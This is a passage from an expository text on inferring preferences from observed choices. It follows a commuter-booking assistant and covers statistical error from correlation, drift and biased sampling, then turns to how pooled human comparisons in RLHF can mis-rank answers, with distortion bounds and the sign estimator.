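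Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), a group that includes Regenwetter, defended the original analysis in *Reply*. They used an older test that counts how often a student switches choices between one presentation of a pair and the next. It rejected independence in only about 3% of 540 cases. They also argued that Birnbaum's tests have unknown error rates, and reported that his findings did not recur when they applied his tests to the same students' answers about the other two sets of gambles.

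The older test could easily miss a gradual change, though, because it covers only one pair of gambles at a time. In 20 answers, someone with a constant probability of 0.82 switches about 5.6 times on average, compared with about 4.6 times for someone who changes after the fourth round, as that student did. The test's standard error is about 2, so it would rarely detect the difference. A better reason to doubt the findings about individual students is that they did not recur.

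Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, points to more striking cases from other experiments, where some people reversed all 20 of their answers between two blocks of questions. If answers were independent draws from fixed probabilities, the chance of a complete reversal between two given blocks would be at most one in a million. Birnbaum thinks a person has one set of preferences within a block, makes occasional slips, and may have a different set in a later block. The two sides agree that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. They disagree about whether choice shares contain all the information in the data, as an agent that learns by counting choices assumes.

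### Correlated choices carry less information

Suppose the commuter often repeats their last choice. On each trip, they take the same train as last time with probability 0.5, and otherwise choose afresh with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The long-run shares are the same as before, but successive choices now have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation is 0.25 for choices two trips apart, 0.125 for three, and so on.

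These correlations increase the variance of an observed share by a factor of about

1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3.

So 100 trips give about as much information as 33 independent ones. About half of the trips repeat the one before, so the record contains only about 50 fresh choices. Some of these count once and others four or five times, which makes the average less accurate than an equal-weighted average of 50 fresh choices. If the correlation between successive trips is ρ and shrinks geometrically as trips get further apart, n trips are equivalent to n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent observations.

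The bound on the expected L1 distance rises from 0.141 to 0.245. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for chains of this kind replaces n with n/3, which raises the 95% bound over sets of options from 0.31 to 0.54. The plug-in rule also makes more mistakes, because the observed morning share falls below 0.45 in about 26% of records instead of 14%. If the commuter tended to alternate between trains, the correlation would be negative and counting would be more accurate than the usual bounds suggest. With ρ = −0.5, 100 trips would be as informative as 300 independent ones.

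The assistant can make up for this loss of accuracy by recording three times as many trips. But if it ignores the order of the trips, it also makes an error that more trips do not reduce. After a morning trip, the probability of another is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The probability of repeating a noon trip is 0.65, and that of repeating an evening trip is 0.60. Booking the same train as last time is therefore worth 0.69 on average, while always booking the morning train is worth 0.50. An assistant that ignores the order loses 0.19 per trip, however many trips it records. It can avoid this loss by keeping three separate counts, one for each train the commuter might have taken last time.

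Correlation that doesn't fade with time is worse. Suppose the assistant wants the commuter's year-round probabilities but has only watched them in winter, and the season gives every pair of recorded choices a correlation of 0.1. The variance of an observed share after n trips is then p(1 − p) × (0.1 + 0.9/n), so the share is never more precise than one from ten independent observations, however many winter trips the assistant records.

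### How much old data should an agent keep?

People also change for good. Suppose the commuter's probability of taking the morning train falls by d with every trip. If the assistant uses only the last m trips, their average age is about m/2, so the observed share is too high by about dm/2. The variance of the share is at most 1/(4m). The average squared error is therefore about

1/(4m) + (dm/2)².

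A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length,

m = (1/(2d²))^(1/3).

For example, suppose the morning probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5 over 400 trips, so d = 0.001. The best window is then about 79 trips.

| Trips used | Standard deviation (upper limit) | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 0.112 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
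| Last 79 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.07 |
| Last 200 | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.11 |
| All 400 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

At the best window, the typical error is proportional to the cube root of d, so it would halve only if the commuter changed eight times more slowly. A longer record does not reduce it. The same reasoning applies to the L1 distance. If the true distribution moves by D in L1 distance per trip, the expected error is at most √((k − 1)/m) + Dm/2. For three trains and D = 0.002, this bound is smallest at the same window of 79 trips, where it is about 0.24.

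An assistant that uses every recorded trip can keep choosing the worse ticket for a very long time. Suppose it chooses only between the morning and flexible tickets, and the decline continues at the same rate. The flexible ticket, worth 0.45, becomes the better choice after 450 trips. But the share of morning trips in the whole record doesn't fall below 0.45 until trip 900, so the assistant switches 450 trips late. By then the commuter has stopped taking the morning train altogether. An assistant that uses only the last 79 trips switches about 40 trips late.

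In practice, the agent doesn't know d. It can compare several window lengths by how well each would have predicted past choices. If it knows when a sudden change happened, such as new office hours, it can start counting again from that date.

Drift does less harm if the person's choice probabilities eventually settle. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still discovering what each option is worth and chooses by the logit formula based on their current beliefs. The paper splits the counting error into sampling error and drift. Sampling error is the gap between the observed shares and the average of the person's changing probabilities. Drift is the gap between that average and the probabilities the person will end up with. If the person's errors about their own values add up to at most √t over t choices, both gaps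 shrink like 1/√t, apart from a logarithmic factor. With three options, 10,000 choices and σ = 1 in the logit formula, the bound on the largest error in any option's probability is 0.053 from sampling (with 95% confidence) and 0.005 from drift.

### When the agent must also infer the payoffs

The agent calculates regret using its assumed payoffs u(a,x), which may differ from the true ones. Suppose the assistant values the flexible ticket at 0.45, but the commuter values it at 0.55 because they enjoy not having to plan. The assistant learns to book the morning train and calculates zero regret, but loses 0.05 on every trip. In general, if every assumed payoff is within e of the true one, the value of each action is off by at most e, so the true regret can exceed the calculated regret by up to 2e, however accurately the agent estimates p.

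Choices may not contain enough information for the agent to infer the payoffs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a person who picks the same option every time. These choices are equally consistent with a person who values only that option and one who values all the options the same. Any guess the agent makes will be wrong by a fixed amount about at least one of these two people, however many choices it observes.

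The agent can still learn what to do in this case. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent copies the person's previous choice at every step, its total regret is at most 1 more than the person's. But it doesn't learn how much the person would mind getting something else.

An inconsistent person reveals more. With the logit formula and a known σ, the difference between the values of two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, divided by σ. For the commuter, with σ = 1, the value of the morning train exceeds that of the noon train by ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. The record of 44, 34 and 22 trips gives 0.26 instead. This error shrinks with more data, but it can be much larger than the error in the shares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it is at most 2/(σκ) times the largest error in any share, where κ is the smallest true or observed probability. If κ is 0.2 and σ is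 1, an error of 0.02 in a share can become an error of up to 0.2 in a value.

The formula contains only the product σ·w(x), so an agent that doesn't know σ can't determine the scale of the values. A commuter who cares twice as much about which train they take, but is half as attentive, chooses with the same probabilities. Reversing the signs of both σ and w(x) also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the agent must assume the sign of σ to tell which options the person prefers. A person who tends to pick what they like can produce the same record as someone with the opposite tastes who tends to pick what they dislike. The second explanation is absurd for trains, but the agent needs general knowledge of people to rule it out, because the record fits both.

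### Pooling answers from people who differ

Developers of language models rarely have thousands of choices from one person, so they combine choices from many people. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single logit model to everyone's comparisons, as if one person had made them all. If people's preferences differ, the fitted model can rank the wrong answer higher even with unlimited data.

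In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give an example in which 70% of people value a new option at 1 relative to the existing one, and the other 30% value it at −M. Suppose M is 10 and everyone chooses by the logit formula with σ = 1. People in the larger group then pick the new option 73% of the time, and those in the smaller group almost never do, so it is chosen in 51.2% of comparisons. The fitted model therefore ranks the new option higher, although its average relative value is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3.

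A population in which everyone values the new option at 0.047 would also choose it 51.2% of the time. With only one answer from each person, no method can tell the two populations apart, and asking more people would only make the estimate of that 51.2% more precise.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much value such confusion can lose. They assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the logit formula, with a parameter β in the role of σ. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. If each person gives one answer, every method has a distortion of at least

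(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 5, someone who values one option at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. The lower bound on distortion is then 2.53, so for some populations even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average value. Nash learning from human feedback matches this bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large.

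These bounds arise because the logit formula is curved. If the probability of choosing an option rose in a straight line with its value, we could work out the average value from the overall share. But someone who almost always rejects an option can't reject it much more often, however much they dislike it.

Repeated answers from the same people would help. Two independent answers from one person agree half the time in the population where everyone is nearly indifferent, and 72% of the time in the divided population. Birnbaum's 2011 paper has such data from 327 people who answered the same ten questions about gambles twice. For one pair of gambles, 78% of people gave the same answer both times, compared with the 55% expected if the two answers had been independent draws from the pooled shares. Gölz and colleagues note that many answers to each question from a single person would reveal that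 person's values up to an added constant. They also show that RLHF and Nash learning keep the same lower bound when each person gives several answers, so developers would need a method that uses information about which answers came from the same person.

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues works with one answer per person, but it assumes that people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. Under this assumption, two options with the same average value each win half of their comparisons, and an option with a higher average value wins more than half, so the majority is right about every pair. RLHF can still go wrong in this case because it fits the size of each majority, which gives people with strong opinions too little weight. The sign estimator uses only the direction of each majority, which in practice means changing the loss function used to train the model.

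When values are a weighted sum of known features, Aouad and colleagues prove that the estimator's error shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons instead of the usual four. They also tested the method on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. The estimated direction of the average person's values was off by 41 degrees instead of 63, and the model disagreed with the population in 8% of comparisons instead of 12%.

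However, the sign estimator would not fix the example with the 30% who strongly object. The values in that example are far from symmetric, and the new option wins a majority, so the sign estimator picks it too. A developer with only one answer per person can't use those answers to check whether the symmetry assumption holds.

### Should AI systems learn from observed behaviour at all?

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that developers should avoid training AI systems to match observed human behaviour before release, wherever they have an alternative. Of the survey errors they list, only sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. However large the sample, the people who answer may differ from those the system will affect, some people refuse to answer, and those who do answer tend to agree with the question or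 to pick the first or last option.

Suppose half of a population prefers option A and half prefers option B, but 60% of the first group answers a survey and only 40% of the second group does. Option A then gets 60% of the answers instead of 50%, a bias of 0.10. The standard deviation of the observed share is also about 0.10 with 25 answers and falls as the survey grows, so in any larger survey the bias is bigger than the typical sampling error.

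Rodemann and colleagues also object that people often break principles they accept. Their main example is intransitive choice, which they attribute to people losing track of many options. A system that copied these choices would imitate the confusion instead of serving the person's interests. They would rather have developers state principles in advance. A system that asks about preferences could, for instance, assume transitivity and skip any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. The experiments with five gambles offer little support for their example, since both Regenwetter and Birnbaum concluded that most of the apparent intransitivity had other explanations. Intransitivity may be more common with many options.

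They illustrate their position by comparing two ways of generating text from the same language model. The first scored higher for resemblance to human writing, 87 against 83. The second scored higher on a formula combining coherence and variety, 90 against 82, and human judges preferred its text for coherence 66% of the time and for fluency 59% of the time.

This is good evidence that what people write is a poor guide to what they like to read. But the judges' preferences are also observed choices, and without them we would have no reason to trust the formula over the measure of resemblance. Anyone who replaces observed behaviour with stated principles still needs a way to check whether people want what the principles produce.

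Biased choices can also be informative if the agent knows something about the bias. Suppose 10% of raters always pick whichever answer they see first, and the rest choose answer A with probability 0.48. If A always comes first, it wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 53% of comparisons, and the wrong answer would still win with unlimited data. If the order is random, A wins 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 48%, so the answer that the unbiased raters prefer comes out ahead. Rodemann and colleagues accept that statistics has remedies for many of these biases, and describe the assumptions behind those remedies as principles that developers should state openly. They also acknowledge the case for learning from behaviour when the goal is good performance on a well-defined task, where training on human feedback has let smaller models match or beat larger ones. The main remaining dispute is how far to trust behaviour when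 nobody has examined how it came about.

### Predicting choices under new conditions

An agent often needs to predict choices in conditions that differ from the recorded ones. The L1 distance between its estimate and the new distribution is at most

L1 distance from p̂ to the old distribution + L1 distance from the old distribution to the new one.

More records reduce only the first term. To bound the second, the agent needs an assumption about how the person will respond to the change.

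Suppose the railway cancels the noon train, and the assistant assumes only that the commuter ranks the trains each day and takes the highest-ranked one that runs. The 30% of trips previously taken at noon must now move to the morning or evening train, but the record can't show how they would be split. The morning train's new probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. Luce's rule gives 0.71, but a million recorded trips on the three trains would fit 0.5 or 0.8 equally well. This doesn't affect the decision, because the morning ticket is worth at least 0.5, which is more than the flexible ticket and no less than the evening one.

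If the railway cancels the morning train instead, the probability that the commuter chooses the noon train could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Luce's rule predicts 0.6, so an assistant that relies on it books the noon train. If the commuter's second choice after the morning train is always the evening one, the noon ticket is worth 0.3 and the evening ticket 0.7, and the assistant loses 0.4 on every trip.

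The choice of comparisons creates a similar problem for language models. Because a single logit model doesn't fit people with different preferences, the scores it assigns depend on which answers people compared. Gölz and colleagues prove that when developers also limit how far training may move the model from its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β. Nash learning's distortion stays at about β/2 in both cases.

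A simpler remedy for the commuter's assistant is to collect data under the new conditions. After 100 independent trips without the morning train, the observed noon share will be within 0.136 of the true share with 95% confidence. Data from before the cancellation could not guarantee this accuracy, however many trips were recorded.
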